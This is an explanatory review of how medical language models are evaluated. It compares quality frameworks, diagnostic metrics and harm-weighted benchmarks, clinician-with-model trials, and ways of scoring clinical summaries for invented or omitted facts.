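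### The many meanings of "usefulness"

Yang and colleagues found in their August 2026 review that raters often mean different things by the same word. The reviewers had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five of the 71 studies in the review did not define any of the qualities they rated.

Suppose a patient asks about a headache, and the model gives simple, well-written advice but omits the symptoms that should send someone to hospital. The answer deserves a high score if "useful" means clear, but a low one if it means complete.

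The reviewers had to interpret the definitions themselves, and another team might have classified some qualities differently. QUEST counts advice that a patient can act on as usefulness, while Yang and colleagues count it as relevance. QUEST also treats how current an answer is as a separate quality, while Yang and colleagues make it part of accuracy. These choices are all reasonable, but they mean that the categories in even two careful summaries of the field don't match exactly.

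The scales also varied, from three points to twelve, and only two studies relied solely on an established instrument, such as DISCERN, a 1998 questionnaire for judging written information about treatments. According to Yang and colleagues, 22 of the 71 studies had one or two raters, and only 21 had the six or more that QUEST recommends for clinical uses. In some studies, clinicians judged whether patients would find an answer easy to understand, though patients could have judged this better.

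### Why the frameworks multiply

Hua and colleagues list 11 frameworks. *Large language models in healthcare* lists nine works on evaluation, including QUEST and a 2025 expert consensus on testing models with past cases. No work appears on both lists, partly because Hua and colleagues searched only for work on chatbots and conversational agents. Still, the lack of overlap suggests that authors may be missing one another's work.

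The best-documented cause is that reviewers survey the field, find no accepted standard, and propose their own. Tam and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and *Large language models in healthcare* all did this. Each had a reasonable case, but together they added four more candidates. Academic careers may encourage the habit, since a new framework is easier to publish than a test of somebody else's, though this is conjecture because none of these works investigates its authors' motives.

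Specialists also say that general frameworks neglect the particular risks of their fields. Ma and colleagues cite QUEST but argue that nursing still lacked a comprehensive framework. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, similarly argue that broad reviews had not examined the distinctive risks of mental health care in detail. The belief that specialties need their own treatment is well documented, but whether they need their own lists of qualities is less clear. Ma and colleagues say that future frameworks should check whether a model follows the nursing process and uses nursing's standard terms. These checks are among the best reasons to have a separate framework for nursing, but Ma and colleagues' framework does not yet set them out clearly.

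Privacy is a more speculative cause. Hospitals can't freely share patients' records, so each may have to build its own test. Ma and colleagues suggest that limited access to real data may partly explain why few studies have tested models on communication with patients. But hospitals could still use the same definition of completeness, because a list of qualities contains no patient data.

Companies that test their own products may also add to the confusion. Hua and colleagues say that users often have to rely on advertising and marketing claims, and Bielick and colleagues argue that benchmarks reflect the priorities of developers and institutions more than those of patients. Neither group shows that companies caused the spread of checklists. Universities and hospitals did most of the work on the four frameworks here, although a Microsoft employee co-wrote HAICEF.

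Models also change quickly, and Hua and colleagues call generative AI a "moving target" that outpaces the standards for testing it. Exam questions become less informative once most models answer nearly all of them correctly, and new abilities need new tests. These changes better explain why people keep writing new questions than why they keep redefining accuracy, because an answer that contradicts the patient's chart is as wrong now as it was in 2023.

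### The case for testing each task separately

Bielick and colleagues, writing in PLOS Digital Health in May 2026, see the number of frameworks as a symptom of the lack of shared principles, which more checklists will not cure. Their own five principles are:

- **Local:** test the model on the patients and in the setting where people will use it.
- **Task-specific:** test the job that the model will actually do.
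- **Agile:** keep testing after launch, because patients, treatments and models change.
- **Reflective:** state whose values and priorities the chosen measures serve.
- **Community-partnered:** give patients and others whom the model affects real power over what to measure and whether to use it.

They support the second principle with a study of 2,400 real patient cases, in which general-purpose models could not reliably order the right diagnostic tests or give consistent answers when the prompt changed. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the study is weak evidence of how well current ones perform. A better argument is that a stronger model does not fix errors that come from measuring the wrong thing. For example, a developer might use the amount of care patients receive as a measure of how ill they are. People who struggle to get care would then look healthier than they are, however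 accurately the model predicted the amount of care.

The authors also imagine two hospitals using the same AI tool to read scans. At a large academic centre, it gives a second opinion to radiologists who specialise in one part of the body, so the hospital should test it on complex cases that require earlier scans and the patient's history. At a community hospital with many uninsured patients, it supports general radiologists who have no specialist nearby. That hospital should test it on the lower-quality images its equipment produces, and check whether it spares patients the cost of unnecessary follow-up scans. Both hospitals want to know whether the tool is accurate and safe, but neither could learn what it needs from the other's test.

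The main objection is cost. Bielick and colleagues cite a survey of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, in which only 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. Hospitals with less money were less likely to run these checks. A single hospital may also never see enough patients with a rare disease for a meaningful test. Bielick and colleagues accept this, and suggest that similar hospitals pool their results or that hospitals use the tool only for common conditions.

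However, hospitals need shared definitions to pool their results. If one hospital counts every fracture the tool overlooks as a miss, and another counts only those that would have changed the treatment, their combined total does not give either hospital a useful error rate. Local testing for rare diseases therefore depends on the common definitions that Bedi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues want.

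The definitions would have to be more precise than QUEST's, under which a comprehensive answer covers "all critical aspects of the user's query" but raters still have to decide what is critical. A workable definition might be that a comprehensive answer contains every item on a list that experts wrote before seeing the answer. For a summary, the list would hold the important facts in the patient's record, and for a diagnosis, the conditions a careful doctor would consider. The hospitals would share the definition and the way of counting, but each task would have its own list.

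Researchers could test whether a shared definition of "comprehensive" helps by asking two groups of doctors to rate the same answers, one group with the definition and the other with only the word. They could compare how closely the doctors in each group agree with each other, then check whether the ratings predict the mistakes that doctors make when they rely on those answers.

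## Testing a model that supports diagnosis

A model that listed fifty diseases for each patient could cover every condition a careful doctor would consider, but the list would be almost useless. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, so testers need several.

### What to measure

A differential diagnosis is a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. The usual way to score one is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right disease is among the model's first k suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank also accounts for the right disease's position in the list. The model earns 1 point if the right disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and the tester averages the points over all cases.

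Suppose model A lists the right disease first in half of its cases and omits it from its list in the rest, while model B always lists it third. A scores higher on top-1 accuracy (50% to 0%) and on mean reciprocal rank (0.50 to 0.33), but B scores higher on top-3 accuracy (100% to 50%). A doctor who will check all three suggestions should therefore prefer B, while a patient who reads only the first should prefer A.

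Testers also have to decide which diagnosis counts as correct. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared the diagnoses of an AI agent called MIRA with the discharge diagnoses in real hospital records. MIRA matched 88.9% of them overall, with rates ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. But the records may omit some of what the doctors saw when the patient arrived, so a mismatch is not always the agent's mistake.

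A doctor also needs to know when to doubt the model. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy and which HELM also tested. To calculate expected calibration error, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure is penalized 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

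Models also recommend tests, which cost money and can cause harm. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the models' tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile, so it makes sense to look at cost and accuracy together.

### Ten emergencies in a hundred cases

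Imagine two systems that each diagnose the same 100 patients, 10 of whom have an emergency such as a heart attack.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 80 | 76 |
| Emergencies missed | 8 | 1 |
| Ordinary errors | 12 | 23 |

X is more accurate, but it misses eight emergencies out of ten. To compare the two, someone has to say how many ordinary errors are as bad as one missed emergency. If that number is w, the total harm is

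X: 12 + 8w  
Y: 23 + w

The totals are equal when 7w = 11, so Y is better if a missed emergency counts as more than about 1.6 ordinary errors. Most people would probably give a missed emergency far more weight than that and choose Y, but X would rank first on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

Measuring calibration would not necessarily reveal the problem. If X assigned 80% confidence to its answer for every patient, its expected calibration error would be zero, because it is right in 80 cases out of 100, even though it is right in only two out of ten emergencies.

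Which system is better also depends on how common emergencies are where a hospital uses it. Suppose both systems keep the same error rates but are used in a clinic where only one patient in 100 has an emergency. Per 100 patients, X would make about 13.2 ordinary errors and miss 0.8 emergencies, while Y would make about 25.3 ordinary errors and miss 0.1 emergencies. Y would then be better only if a missed emergency counts as more than about 17 ordinary errors. Two hospitals could both count a missed emergency as 10 ordinary errors and still be right to buy different systems. A universal framework could require everyone to report missed emergencies separately, but no single ranking of the two systems would be right for both hospitals.

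### Five stages of a case

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in steps and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous other points. They ran every case three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

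The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. But they counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A model that named five of six correct diseases failed, and so did one that named all six and added a wrong one. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. That gap is a real weakness, but the failure rate does not mean that the models overlooked a dangerous disease in 80% of cases.

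Rao and colleagues also introduced a single score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot the five accuracies on a five-sided radar chart and divide the area inside the model's line by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a, b, c, d and e, this works out as

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

The new score ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 across the models, a wider spread than their plain accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Much of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together, and the order of the models barely changed (the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.98). The formula also doesn't always reward balance. A model with 0.8 at every stage scores 0.64, while one with perfect marks at three neighbouring stages and 0.5 at the other two has the same average but scores 0.65. The score depends partly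 on the order of the chart's axes, so the second model would score 0.60 if its two weak stages were not next to each other.

The newest models in the study included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

### Making the model ask

The MSD cases give the model the next findings whether or not it asks for them, while a real doctor has to decide what to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a test built around this difference using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

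The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals only what the first requests. If the model orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the model was on the wrong track. A third model judges the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. The evaluation also totals the cost, using $300 for each visit and test prices from an American health system's price list.

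| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3 is far more accurate than GPT-4o but costs almost three times as much per case, so o3 ranks higher on accuracy and GPT-4o on cost. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's own system, in which one model (here o3) plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading theory and another who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

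The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks. The 21 doctors were generalists working on the 56 newest cases, and they could not consult colleagues, books or the internet. The journal also picks its cases for difficulty. Every patient in SDBench has something seriously wrong, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often a system finds disease in healthy people.

A later version, published in Science in October 2026, dealt with some of these problems. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal's cases, while doctors scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On emergency admissions at American hospitals, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Its score was therefore 2.3 times the doctors' when they could look things up and 1.7 times on the emergency cases, down from about four times in the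 first version. Microsoft designed both the test and the system, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients.

The amount of information can also affect which model performs better. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of emergency intensive care, DeepSeek V3.1 beat GPT-5.1 by 68.5% to 64.7% when both were given only the first 24 hours of data. With the complete record, GPT-5.1 led by 59.2% to 57.1%. These gaps are small and may be due to chance, but a hospital that wants help on the first day should at least test models on first-day data.

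### Scoring the harm

Other researchers have tried to make the score reflect how much harm an error could cause. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, expanded in 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues made 100 cases, with ten variants of each, from real questions that Stanford primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and 1 means that taking it could. The benchmark therefore covers treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis.

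The main score combines two fractions, both weighted by severity:

- precision, the share of the model's recommendations that experts thought appropriate
- recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended

Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms as 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. That is a reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

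Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have resulted in such errors in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which would not have been counted in a benchmark that measured only bad advice. But the grading was strict, and an action that the model implied but did not state often counted as an omission. The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the model's answer as a complete plan.

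NOHARM and SDBench also favor different choices. The physicians who rated actions for NOHARM ignored cost, while SDBench counts the cost of every test. Ordering a safe but expensive test with a small benefit could improve a model's score on NOHARM and worsen its result on SDBench.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced the CSEDB benchmark in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*. It has 2,069 open-ended questions and 30 criteria, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness, each weighted from 1 to 5. Six models averaged 57.2% overall and performed 13.3% worse in high-risk scenarios.

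The choice of weights affects how X and Y compare. CSEDB gives a weight of 5 to recognising life-threatening symptoms and 3 to diagnosing common diseases. With those weights, X's errors add up to 12 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 76 and Y's to 23 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 74, almost a tie. With NOHARM's weights for moderate and severe harm, the totals are 288 and 208, so Y does much better. Both benchmarks calculate their real scores in more complicated ways, but the two teams made different decisions about how much worse a severe error is.

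MedGPT scored highest on CSEDB, 15.3% ahead of the next model. Its maker, Medlinker, employs the benchmark's first author. DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, and a version of it was also one of the six models tested. Neither fact proves bias, but an independent team should repeat the test before a hospital relies on the results.

Evidence is mixed on how far an LLM judge can be trusted to assess harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which scores medical answers with a jury of models, cites a study in which LLM judges hardly agreed at all on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wu and colleagues' judge did much better, agreeing with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). It probably did better because its task was easier. It checked whether an answer contained particular actions, and the physicians had already decided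 how harmful it would be to omit or include each one.

### Doctors with and without a model

In most hospitals a doctor will read the model's suggestions and then decide, so the score that matters is the doctor's. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to solve difficult kidney cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a similar trial in which 68 students could use ordinary resources with or without ChatGPT-4o. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts the results of an older trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked on general cases.

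In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources given by a system called CORA and could change their own answer. The study did not use random assignment.

| Study | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, general cases | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
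| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5%, on a subset |
| Student trial, rheumatology | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

The model's own score is a poor guide to how much it helps. In the 2024 trial, the model scored about 90% and added two points, which could have been chance. In the kidney trial, the model scored 77.1% and added 20 points. The trials used different cases and scoring, and the comparison group could use its normal reference sources in the 2024 trial but had no competing resources in the kidney trial. The students did better with the model than the model did alone, so a person and a model together can also outperform either one alone.

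In the kidney trial, doctors often rejected good advice. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers. They rarely fell for bad advice, and only one of their 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Before seeing any suggestions, the doctors in the GPT-5 group scored 25.4%, while the group without it scored 37.2%. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the difference may have been chance. Either way, a before-and-after comparison would have put the benefit at 32 points instead of 20.

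Chanda and colleagues found more harm from bad advice. CORA led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. When CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it, doctors who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no supporting source. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the difference is large. A test of the model alone would count all 48 of CORA's wrong answers the same.

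The newest model in these trials was GPT-5.4, which Wu and colleagues gave to physicians in April 2026. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI but still scored below many of the AI systems alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Including all of its suggestions would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's.

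All of these studies used written cases or questions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without a model that commented on their notes as they wrote them. In the 2,000 records that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the model.

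The model's effect on patients was less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the model lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect.

Here too, the clinicians made limited use of the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the most serious alerts and rated only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

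Deaths and hospital admissions would be the most convincing evidence, but they are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Few hospitals could run even one trial that large, let alone one for every new model.

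## Testing a model that summarises patient records

A patient's record can have many good summaries, because two doctors could keep different facts and both summarise it well. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the notes on each patient had a median length of 2,971 words, and the models' summaries had a median of about 329. A summary about a ninth as long as the notes has to leave facts out, so a tester can't treat every missing fact as a mistake.

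Testers therefore look for particular kinds of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found these examples in notes by commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a written note:

- an invention: the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy
- an omission: the doctor told the patient that it looked like gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis
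- an error of time: a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange became one that the clinic had done that day
- an error of attribution: a grandmother's cancer became the mother's

Testers also judge whether a summary is short, well organised and useful to the person reading it.

### ROUGE and BERTScore

The cheapest method is to compare the summary with a reference summary that a clinician wrote. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that the two have in common. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. One common version of the score is

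score = 2 × shared items / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The patient has asthma and is allergic to penicillin."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has asthma and is not allergic to penicillin. | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Asthmatic, with a penicillin allergy. | 0.14 | 0 |

The summary that could kill the patient has far higher ROUGE scores than the correct one. For long documents, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* treats a ROUGE-1 above 0.4 and a ROUGE-2 above 0.2 as close to the reference. The dangerous summary passes both thresholds, while the correct one fails both.

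BERTScore penalises different wording less. It uses a language model called BERT to represent each word, in its context, as a list of numbers, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Allergy" can therefore raise the score when the other text says "allergic". But BERT can also give similar numbers to words with very different consequences, because such words often appear in similar contexts, and one wrong word has little effect on an average over hundreds. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" when it was moderate. That error could lead to the wrong treatment, but it would hardly change either score.

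Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore agrees well with clinicians. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies that used real patient records. Only 11 involved summarisation, compared with 122 on decision support, and only three had checked automatic scores against human ratings. In the one on clinical summaries, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.22 with clinicians' ratings of completeness and 0.16 with their ratings of correctness, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.18 with both. Correlations were higher for the conclusions of PET scan reports, at about 0.40 for both methods and 0.57 for the best method, which researchers had adapted to such reports.

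Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, tested the scores another way, by having models rewrite clinical notes with no change of meaning, small changes, or large ones. A good score should fall as the changes get larger. The average correlation with the size of the change was 0.05 for ROUGE-2, 0.23 for ROUGE-L and 0.43 for BERTScore, but at least 0.92 for every method that used a language model to judge the content. This was a fairly easy test, though, because large changes of meaning are easier to spot than a single missing allergy.

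The reference can also be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A model scored against such a note would lose points for correctly reporting what the clinician got wrong.

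### PDSQI-9, a rubric with nine items

A rubric lets raters compare a summary directly with the patient's notes, without a reference summary. Croxford and colleagues gave their LLM judge a rubric called PDSQI-9, which they had adapted from an older questionnaire for notes written by physicians. The older questionnaire did not address problems typical of language models, such as invented facts. The table lists the nine items in PDSQI-9 and how well physicians agreed on each, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters.

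| Item | What the rater looks for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Points to the right source notes | 0.765 |
| Succinct | Brief and without repetition | 0.663 |
| Thorough | Covers every pertinent issue | 0.421 |
| Organized | Helps the reader follow the patient's course | 0.400 |
| Accurate | Contains no incorrect information | 0.394 |
| Useful | Relevant and informative | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and what care to plan | 0.308 |
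| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | 0.146 |
| Stigmatizing | Free of stigmatizing language | All raters agreed on 87% of summaries |

To validate the rubric, the team used real notes on 200 patients in Wisconsin and Illinois. GPT-4o wrote half of the summaries and two smaller models wrote the rest. The team told the smaller models, and sometimes GPT-4o, to make mistakes so that the quality would vary. Seven physicians then completed 779 ratings.

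The overall ICC was 0.867, which is good by Koo and Li's rule, but alpha was only 0.575. The main reason for the gap is probably that this form of the ICC describes the average of several raters, which is steadier than any one rater's score. A standard formula converts it to the figure for a single rater, where k is the number of raters:

single = average / (k − (k − 1) × average)

A reliability of 0.867 for the average of five raters' scores corresponds to about 0.57 for a single rater, which is only moderate. A hospital that has one doctor read each summary should expect roughly the single-rater reliability.

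Physicians agreed most on citations and brevity, and much less on accuracy and usefulness, which matter more. This is partly because the median score for both accuracy and comprehensibility was 5 out of 5, which left few real differences to detect. The rubric, PDSQI-9, separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from small models told to make errors. This result doesn't show that the rubric could separate two good products. The rubric also has no pass mark.

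The LLM judge's ICC of 0.818 measures agreement between the median score from seven physicians and the median score from seven runs of the judge, across 40 summaries. On a second task, listing a patient's problems from a daily note, its ICC fell to 0.710. The judge costs about five cents per run.

A judge can also show good overall agreement while being poor at detecting one kind of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how reliably a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with 0.5 equal to chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing in the note to check. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then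 looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

### CREOLA's count of errors

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors instead of rating quality. They ran 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or procedure, in which GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 mock consultations. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes on a platform called CREOLA. Two of them reviewed each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

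| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the inventions) | 286 (16.7% of the omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an invention was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors (77%). Notes averaged about 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major inventions each.

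The invention rate of 1.47% is per sentence, and the average note had 29 sentences. If the errors were spread at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained an invention and 47% a clinically relevant omission. The two studies involved different tasks, but their invention rates are much closer when both are counted per document. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review in which rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Readers can't interpret that range without knowing what each study counted.

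Changes to the prompt made a large difference. One revision cut major inventions from 4 to 1 across 25 notes and major omissions from 24 to 10. When GPT-4 first had to extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, major inventions rose from 4 to 25. (Listing the facts helped Fox and colleagues' judges to check a note, so a step that improves checking can still harm writing.)

In another experiment, none of the 25 notes had a major omission. That is encouraging, but a model that left something important out of one note in nine would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Asgari and colleagues had also refined the prompts over several rounds, so a fresh set of consultations would be a better test of the final version.

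### How much depends on the reviewer

Fox and colleagues' census shows how much an error rate depends on who or what counts the errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. One AI model proposed errors, and models from two companies then tried to refute each one. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which probably made invented names and dates more common. Without those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld all 12.

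The team then reviewed 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes a second time, with a more lenient instruction. The stricter of the two models confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before signing. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two hospitals could therefore agree on what an omission is, test the same product on the same patients, and get very different error rates because they gave their reviewers different instructions.

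### Summaries in a working hospital

Both of those studies used mock or recorded consultations. The best 2026 evidence from real use comes from a pilot at Stanford Health Care. Its results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May, according to Stanford University (2026). From August to October 2025, a program built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a nightly summary of each patient's stay in one medical unit. Doctors could use or ignore the draft when they discharged the patient.

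They used some of the program's text for 219 of 384 discharges. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in two. They judged that 88 of the summaries could have done no harm even without editing, one would probably have caused moderate harm, and none would have caused severe harm.

These figures may make the program look better than it is. The doctors commented on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and poor quality may be why they ignored some of the latter. A doctor who has forgotten a fact also won't report it as missing. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but there was no comparison group, so the program may not have caused the drop. The pilot did not measure what happened to patients after they left.

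Doctors also make mistakes in summaries, so a fair test should compare the model's summaries with theirs. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays, and reviewers rated the two kinds about equal in quality. The models' summaries were more likely to contain errors and scored higher for potential harm, though both scores were low (0.84 for the models and 0.36 for the physicians, on a scale from 0 to 7). In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who revised summaries to meet a quality standard changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Software can count edits easily, but a low count doesn't prove that a summary is good, because the reviewer may have overlooked errors.

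### One summary, two readers

Suppose a summary of an elderly woman's record contains ten statements. The record supports nine of them, and the model invented the tenth. An emergency doctor and a pharmacist each need six facts from the record.

| Fact | Emergency doctor | Pharmacist | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Needs it | Needs it | Yes |
| Takes a blood thinner | Needs it | Needs it | Yes |
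| Heart attack last year | Needs it | | Yes |
| Usual heart tracing | Needs it | | Yes |
| Reason for last admission | Needs it | | Yes |
| Wishes about resuscitation | Needs it | | No |
| Doses of her medicines | | Needs it | No |
| Kidney function | | Needs it | No |
| Drug stopped last month | | Needs it | No |
| Herbal remedy she takes | | Needs it | No |

Precision, the share of the summary's statements that the record supports, is 9/10 for both readers. Coverage, the share of needed facts that the summary contains, is 5/6 for the emergency doctor but only 2/6 for the pharmacist. Averaging the two coverage figures gives 58%, which understates coverage for the doctor and overstates it for the pharmacist.

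A longer summary would help the pharmacist but not the emergency doctor. If the model added the pharmacist's four missing facts, coverage for the pharmacist would rise to 6/6 and precision to 13/14. But the emergency doctor would still have only five of the six facts and would have to find them among 14 statements instead of ten. Precision also gives every invented statement the same weight, so a made-up dose would lower the score no more than a made-up hobby.

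Someone has to list the needed facts before the calculation is possible. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries built around such a list for heart failure, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses a jury of models to check whether key facts are present. The list has to change with the reader and often with the disease.

### Diagnosis and summarisation compared

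| | Supporting a diagnosis | Summarising a record |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | The right disease is on the list, high enough for the doctor to check it | The statements match the record and include what the reader needs |
| Where the truth comes from | Later tests, the final diagnosis or a panel of experts | The record, plus a list of the facts that the reader needs |
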